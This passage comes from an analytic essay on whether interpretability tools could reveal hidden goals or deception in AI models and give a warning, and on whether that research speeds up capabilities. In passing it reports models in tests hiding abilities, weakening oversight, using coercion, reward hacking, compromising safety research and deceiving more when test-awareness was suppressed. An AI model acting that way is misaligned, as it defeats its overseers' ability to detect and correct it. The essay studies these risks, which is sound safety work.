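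Finding one deceptive model also wouldn't prove that alignment is out of reach, since its developers might be able to repair it. To show that they can't, researchers would have to find the hidden goal, apply the best available alignment methods and check whether the goal remains. If it survived many such methods, this would support the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic expected that the failure of its techniques would be a key sign that the problem is insoluble, and that its methods for checking models would convince other people. But the interpretability tool would have to keep working throughout, even though training can teach a model to evade it.

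There may also be no misalignment to find yet. If alignment fails only when systems become much more capable, today's model could be completely honest, and even a perfect analysis of it would give the same result whether or not alignment fails later. Researchers could then use interpretability to distinguish these two cases only if it produced understanding that also applied to future systems.

### A sudden jump in ability

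Soares predicts that alignment will fail in this way, in what he calls a "sharp left turn". He argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities will at some point generalise far beyond its training, but its alignment won't. In his view, a system can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks, but nothing equally strong draws its goals towards what its developers want.

He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because these usually did so. Humans eventually became clever enough to make reproduction their deliberate goal, but they invented contraception instead and went on enjoying food and sex for their own sake. Similarly, a company might see its models keep improving on tests of alignment until one of them makes the jump.

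In a second post, Soares explained why tools for reading models might fail at the same moment. He imagined someone scanning the brains of mammals as they evolved. The scanner decodes the visual system and keeps working as the animals evolve into primates, but after they invent language and abstract mathematics, it can't interpret a thought about topology.

Soares still wanted more interpretability research. But he thought it would solve the hard part of alignment only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the jump, the system was easy to aim at a concept the developers chose, and the tools helped the developers understand the system well enough to aim it. He was sceptical of all three conditions.

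A warning requires less, because nobody has to aim the system at anything. The sharp left turn would prevent a warning only if the jump happened faster than researchers could update their tools and earlier models gave no recognisable sign of it. Soares expects few signs. He wrote that most of the advance evidence he predicts is already available, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

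Others doubt that the jump will happen this way. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision over the AI. Its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

A natural language autoencoder might keep working through a jump in the model's capabilities, because it uses a copy of the model to describe the model's activations. Soares considered an earlier proposal of this kind, in which developers train a second system to report the information the first one holds. He objected that if the second system also becomes far more capable, developers have to keep its reports truthful through the same jump, which is the problem they were trying to solve.

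### Concepts with no human counterpart

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI system doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. If so, researchers might read every number inside it correctly and still be unable to translate its thoughts into human concepts.

Concepts beyond human understanding would prevent a warning only if they included the ones a warning depends on, such as being watched, hiding something or getting rid of an overseer. It wouldn't matter much if people couldn't understand the system's ideas about chemistry, as long as they could still recognise its thoughts about deceiving them.

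So far, models' concepts have often been easier to recognise than this argument suggests. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, describes how the research lab Transluce investigated a small Llama model that ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the activations that were strongest at the word "bigger" had responded to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

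Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that fixing such an error in a five-line program would have been trivial. He and Soares guess that interpretability needs to be 50 to 5,000 times as advanced as it is. The Llama model had learned from human text, so it isn't surprising that its mistake came from human concepts. A system that learns mainly by acting in the world could develop concepts that people have never written about.

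### Hubinger's ladder

In 2022 Evan Hubinger set out eight levels of transparency, which rank interpretability tools, not the difficulty of alignment. At level 1, researchers can understand the parts of a model that they choose to study. At level 2 they can also understand how training produced those parts, and at level 3 they can train on a tool's readings without making the tool unreliable. Levels 4 to 6 repeat these steps for the whole model, so researchers could reliably establish whether it contains, for example, any process that searches for plans. Tools at these levels only have to work on models that aren't trying to evade them. At level 7, tools can detect deception in a model that is trying to evade them, and at level 8 developers can train the deception away.

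*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued in 2023 that the field had reached only level 2, and that only levels 7 and 8 would help against deception. Hubinger was more hopeful about level 6. He thought developers could use tools at that level to prevent deception by keeping a model from acquiring something deception requires, such as long-term goals. But this would be a way to fix the problem, and in a hard world it would fail or come too late.

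The ladder is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out the worst scenario, because level 4 tools can clear a model only if it isn't deceptive, which is what researchers are trying to find out. A warning is easier to get, because it takes only one clear example of deception. Researchers could find one with level 1 tools if they happened to study the right part of a model that hid its deception badly. The ladder would rule out such a warning only if the first models capable of serious deception were already good at hiding it. Hubinger thought a model might hide its deception without any information about the tools, by following a policy of acting aligned until something very strange happens.

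### Would internal evidence convince anyone?

Amodei thinks the debate about AI risk is so polarised partly because nobody can see inside the models. When he wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025, nobody had caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts in a real situation. People had only theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. This made it hard to rally support for dealing with the risk. Evidence from inside a model might persuade people who were not convinced by the arguments.

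Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* casts doubt on this. Redwood studies how to use possibly misaligned AI systems without letting them cause a catastrophe. Suppose a tool predicts that an action will have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, but people can't see how, even after an explanation. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't persuade them to do anything costly, even if excellent theory and experiments supported the tool. Suspicious readings from a deception probe when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape probably wouldn't either. On this view, evidence has to include bad behaviour that many people can understand, and even that may not be enough.

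Google DeepMind's interpretability team agrees that internal evidence isn't enough, but thinks it can help people respond properly to a warning sign. Developers can easily show that something is wrong with a model that misbehaves constantly, but if a model is scheming while avoiding detection, its few harmful acts may look like ordinary mistakes.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Redwood's essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* accepts that internal evidence could give minor or moderate support to one explanation of an AI system's sabotage, but says it probably wouldn't be the main evidence. One reader thought this was a reason to keep developing interpretability tools now. He expected an obvious case of misbehaviour to come first and make people look for its causes. Tools that could already detect those causes would then suddenly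 get much more attention.

Policymakers may discount behavioural evidence too if it comes from a staged test. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, Musheno notes that models in such tests have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and used coercion, but he does not take this as evidence that the models now in use are malicious. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that nobody can tell how much of this behaviour is strategy and how much is a model playing the part of a dangerous AI, so engineers can easily dismiss it. Internal evidence could be useful here even to a sceptical audience, because researchers could check whether the model represented the situation as fiction.

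### Would they act on it?

People may also believe a warning and carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. When people raised concerns about the hull, OceanGate pointed out that it was monitored by sensors. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

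The sensors had measured the damage from inside, but OceanGate had no theory of which readings were dangerous. Its managers had also fired an employee who warned them that the design was unsafe. A company with a good deception probe could make the same mistakes. It might not know which readings were dangerous, and it would have commercial reasons to assume that the one it got was harmless.

As a partial remedy, Redwood's essay suggests that companies could commit in advance to a particular response if a tool gives a particular result, perhaps in a legally binding contract. In effect, people who fear misalignment would be making a bet with people who mostly don't. The two sides would have to agree on the tool and the threshold before anyone knew the result, so nobody would have to be persuaded in the middle of a crisis.

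Such a contract would bind only those who signed it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave the example that if DeepMind refused to run a dangerous system, Facebook might run one two years later and destroy the world. Soares was similarly pessimistic about governments. He noted in 2022 that they had just had a warning shot in the form of a pandemic, and he challenged anyone who expected global coordination on AI to show first that they could achieve it on pandemic preparedness.

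Amodei thinks the length of a slowdown depends on who is ahead. He favours export controls on chips partly because they could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could use to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reach that level at the same time, he expects any slowdown to be "essentially impossible". On that view, evidence from inside an American model would not be enough for a slowdown unless it also convinced China.

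### Has it changed a decision yet?

No company is publicly known to have cancelled a release in 2025 or 2026 because of evidence from inside a model, and no government is publicly known to have changed its policy for that reason. The closest case may be Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. Interpretability has had more influence on training. For example, it led researchers to remove a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested.

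Behaviour has had somewhat more effect. The incidents in cybersecurity exercises led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the higher estimate, but Anthropic released the model anyway. It limited direct access to vetted users because of the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, not its goals.

An earlier result had not stopped a release either. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The analysts complained that the system card gave this finding little prominence under a reassuring headline. A suspicious pattern of activations is unlikely to get a stronger response than this clear change in behaviour did.

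This lowers the value of a warning. In the invented example of a hard world, a tool with a 30% chance of finding a convincing case of deception was worth 4.8 points. If internal evidence alone leads to a response only a tenth as effective, the tool is worth about 0.5 points. But if in half of the cases researchers use the internal evidence to find a situation where the model visibly misbehaves, the value rises to about 2.6 points.

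Redwood's essay therefore advises researchers to use their tools to find such situations. They would have to be careful about how hard they search, because with enough effort they could probably find a prompt that makes any model look misaligned. A sceptical government or rival company would be right to point this out.

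## Does interpretability also speed up AI capabilities?

Interpretability can also add risk, while the examples so far include only the risk it removes. Researchers who learn how a model works may also learn how to build a more capable one. Developers would then reach dangerous systems sooner, with less time to make them safe. The added risk depends on how much interpretability speeds up progress and on how much people would have reduced the danger in the lost time.

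### Induction heads and new architectures

Critics and defenders of interpretability both cite a case that began with induction heads, the circuits that continue patterns in a text. Most language models use attention, which lets each new word draw on every earlier one but takes a lot of memory for long texts. State space models save memory by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

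*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. The idea came from Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who had argued that the ability to do tasks like these accounts for most of what a model can learn from its prompt. In the recall test, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both tests. The better of two existing state space models scored 86% on recall and 36% on the induction test.

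Fu and colleagues then designed a layer, H3, to supply the missing skills. One part stores the previous token, so the layer can detect that "2" came after "a". Another part holds the "2", and a multiplication lets it through when "a" appears again. H3 scored almost 100% on both tests and predicted ordinary text better. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for models of about 125 million parameters.

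| Model | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention throughout) | – | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer. But H3's lead over the older design shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 once both had two attention layers.

Interpretability mainly gave researchers a reason to care about recall, and contributed less to the design. Recall tests predate the research on induction heads. *Zoology* (2023) traces the idea to work from 1969 and 1982, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) tested models on recall.

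*Zoology* also found that recall explained 82% of the remaining gap between attention and a family of designs that includes H3, although such designs had solved the earlier recall test perfectly. This evidence came from a black-box method, comparing the models' predictions word by word. That work led to the next design, BASED. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that BASED generated text 24 times as fast as a standard Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. But on one test of extracting facts from documents, BASED scored 24% and the Transformer 73%. H3 had already fallen far behind both.

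### How much of this reached leading models?

The clearest link between interpretability and a leading model is in Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which also keeps a summary of fixed size. It cut the memory needed for earlier text by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast when the context was a million tokens long. They compared it with rival designs on three small tests, one of which measured recall. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026), 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use it, and November's K3.1 Pro kept all 69.

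So a test that interpretability helped popularize played some part in the design of a model near the frontier. But the rule these layers use to update their summary comes from the 2021 paper on fast weight programmers, and *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) had already combined it with a way of forgetting old information. Interpretability can account for only a small part of K3's efficiency gain over Kimi's previous generation, which Kimi put at about 2.5 times in its July 2026 announcement, counting all changes to the architecture, data and training together. Kimi also said that K3 still trailed the best closed models.

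Recall remains a problem for these designs. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found that a single layer could learn to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs when trained to do so, but that ordinary language training doesn't reliably teach this. Changing the last fifth of training closed the long-distance recall gap with attention but slightly reduced general language ability. They too worked mainly from predictions and artificial tasks, and did not look for circuits.

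Another case concerns "attention sinks", the first few tokens of a text, to which models give far more attention than their content seems to warrant. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding a gate to the output of attention improved training and removed the sinks. The researchers tested many variants and then analyzed why some worked better, so the analysis may not have sped up the discovery much. *Kimi Linear* has a similar gate, and removing it raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67.

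### Register tokens in image models

Looking inside the model mattered more in a case from computer vision. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why Meta's image model DINOv2 did badly with an object-finding method that had worked on its predecessor. DINOv2 splits a picture into patches and computes activations for each. They found that in about 2% of patches, mostly plain background, the activations were roughly ten times as large as elsewhere.

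The researchers trained simple classifiers on these activations. The unusual patches held less information than normal ones about their own position and pixels but much more about the whole image. A classifier could identify a car's model from one unusual patch 85% of the time, compared with 11% from a normal patch. The researchers concluded that the network was using dull patches as scratch paper. When they gave it a few extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose, the oversized activations disappeared.

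The score for finding objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset, but accuracy at classifying images rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. One of the other two image models tested got slightly worse at finding objects. Researchers had proposed extra tokens for translation models in 2020, so the diagnosis gave a known technique a new use. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified the neurons responsible, so developers can get a similar effect by editing activations, without retraining.

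### Selling interpretability as a way to train models

In these cases, other people applied a research finding. Goodfire has sold interpretability tools directly since 2025, with versions for language models, life sciences and robotics. Developers might buy them because, in Goodfire's work on hallucinations, rewards from probes cost far less than rewards from an AI grader. Prasad and colleagues present the method as a general way to supervise open-ended tasks. If it works on other tasks that are expensive to grade, developers could use it to train models they couldn't otherwise afford.

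In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, described how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the gains in ability. The same month, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect cheating as it happens. A model that cheats less is safer and also a better product, because it does the work instead of faking it.

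Leading developers are interested. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's motive was at least partly safety. Goodfire's founders told The Cognitive Revolution that their training techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

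### The case that interpretability does net harm

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie argued that developers will find it easier to use insights about a model's internals to improve its abilities than to oversee it. They can measure speed and accuracy immediately, but they have no comparable measure of safety. His example was the logit lens, which reads words from a model's activations. Safety researchers hoped such tools would expose deception, but the concrete application he could name was a very similar method for making models run faster.

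He expected the danger to grow as the field succeeds. If researchers could rewrite a model like GPT-4 as readable, modular code, they could optimise it in many new ways, and perhaps an AI system could use the code to improve itself. He also worried about "safety washing", in which research makes a company look responsible while the company builds more dangerous systems.

Other critics add that interpretability research makes an unaligned system more useful if developers can use a better understanding of the model's thinking to make it more efficient but not to correct its goals. Segerie quotes an essay that concludes that the chance of ruin will tend to rise if people who care about alignment keep going into interpretability.

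Interpretability has had ten years or more to transform AI development, and the documented gains are modest. That is a fair reply to the strongest version of this concern, but it is awkward for the field because Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, complains that people unfairly deny interpretability a share in recent progress. He cites H3, BASED and registers, and a 2013 method for inspecting image networks that led to a record-breaking classifier. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. On that broad definition, the field has contributed much more to capabilities. Potts also said he had no comparable success story for safety.

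Interpretability probably speeds up AI capabilities more than the public record shows. A company that makes its training more efficient by studying its own models has good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, so the lack of documented cases at the frontier is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Should researchers keep their results private?

Soares advised interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He accepted that publishing might in principle shorten the time available and also improve the odds of success, but suspected that in practice it doesn't. Segerie thought this would leave the field in an odd position, because its results would become too dangerous to publish just as they became useful.

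Keeping interpretability research secret also causes problems. Outside reviewers can't check a safety case that relies on unpublished tools, and researchers elsewhere can't use those tools to audit other models. If an AI company does the research, it can still use it privately to build better models. Sharing the research only with a few trusted developers gives it to those best placed to speed up AI capabilities.

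One compromise is to publish methods for finding hidden goals and hold back findings that mainly make training cheaper, but the two are hard to tell apart in advance. Olsson and colleagues were explaining how models learn from a prompt, and few readers would have guessed that their tests would help someone design an alternative to attention. Selective publication would work better for tools like Goodfire's reward probes, whose use in training is obvious from the start.

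### How much speed-up would cancel the benefit?

Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* explains why the same research can help if alignment is easy and do harm if it is hard. A technique that is too weak for the actual difficulty of alignment still makes a system look aligned, and often makes it more useful. Work on such a technique at best takes people away from better research, and at worst advances capabilities and hides the problem. Martin suggests this is why researchers tend to think that anyone more optimistic than they are is "just working on capabilities".

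The hypothetical tool for revealing hidden goals can illustrate where a speedup does harm. Suppose its side effects also bring dangerous AI forward, and each month lost adds the amounts in the table, which are hypothetical too.

| World | Benefit of the tool | Cost of each lost month | Speed-up that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.45 points | 0.01 points | 45 months |
| Intermediate | 4 points | 0.5 points | 8 months |
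| Hard | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | 2 months |

If the speed-up were three months, the tool would still be worth 2.5 points in the intermediate world but would do 0.4 points of net harm in the hard world. Someone who gives the easy, intermediate and hard worlds probabilities of 5%, 20% and 75% should accept a speed-up of up to about three and a half months.

The amount of leftover risk does not affect the last column by itself, because both the benefit and the cost are shares of it:

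*break-even months = (chance the tool works × removable share) ÷ share of leftover risk that one more month would remove*

In the intermediate world, the tool removes 20% of the leftover risk and an extra month removes 2.5%, so the tool is worth 8 months. In the hard world, the tool removes 1% and a month removes 0.5%, so the tool is worth only 2 months. Although a month reduces risk very little in the hard world, losing more than 2 months would still outweigh the tool's benefit.

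The hard world's figure is also the easiest to change:

- If people there would use extra time to agree on a halt, a month might remove 2% of the risk instead of 0.5%. Two weeks of speed-up would then cancel the benefit.
- If each failure of the tool adds 0.4 points of risk through false confidence, the benefit falls to about 0.4 points and the break-even point to one month.
- If the tool can produce evidence that persuades governments, its value rises to 4.8 points and the break-even point to 12 months. If internal evidence gets only a tenth of that response, the figure is just over one month.

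A single discovery would have to be substantial to speed up AI capabilities by two months. Suppose that AI developers become 2.5 times as efficient every year, which is roughly Kimi's improvement between K2 and K3. A finding that made everyone 5% more efficient would then save about 19 days. Saving two months would take a gain of about 16%, and saving eight months would take about 84%. No documented interpretability finding has clearly produced even a 16% gain at the frontier. But three or four findings worth 5% each would cancel the tool's benefit in the hard world.

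Martin thinks uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment weakens the claim that a given line of research does net harm. He cites Olah's rule that researchers should favour work that reduces risk in some scenarios and wouldn't otherwise be done. Work that companies will pay for anyway doesn't easily meet the second condition.

### Which uses leak the most?

Debugging and shaping training are the uses most likely to speed up capabilities. A method that traces a malicious answer to bad training data can also trace a wrong answer, and developers who can use a probe to reward honesty could use a different one to reward good code. Both uses also fix faults that customers notice, so developers have a reason to adopt them even if they don't care about alignment. If alignment is easy, the speed-up does very little harm. If it is moderately hard, a tool that really prevents deception could justify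 several months of speed-up.

The effect of scientific understanding on capabilities is harder to predict. The work on induction heads began as an attempt to understand models and was later used in model design. Fully reverse engineering models could have a much larger effect, if it ever succeeds.

Audits for hidden goals do less to speed up capabilities, because learning that a model is deceptive does not show anyone how to make it more capable. They can still shorten the time before dangerous AI arrives if an audit that finds no hidden goals persuades a company to release a model earlier. Providing evidence for coordination is the only use that could lengthen that time. In the hypothetical hard world, a warning that delayed dangerous AI by two months would be worth 0.8 points, as much as the tool for revealing hidden goals.
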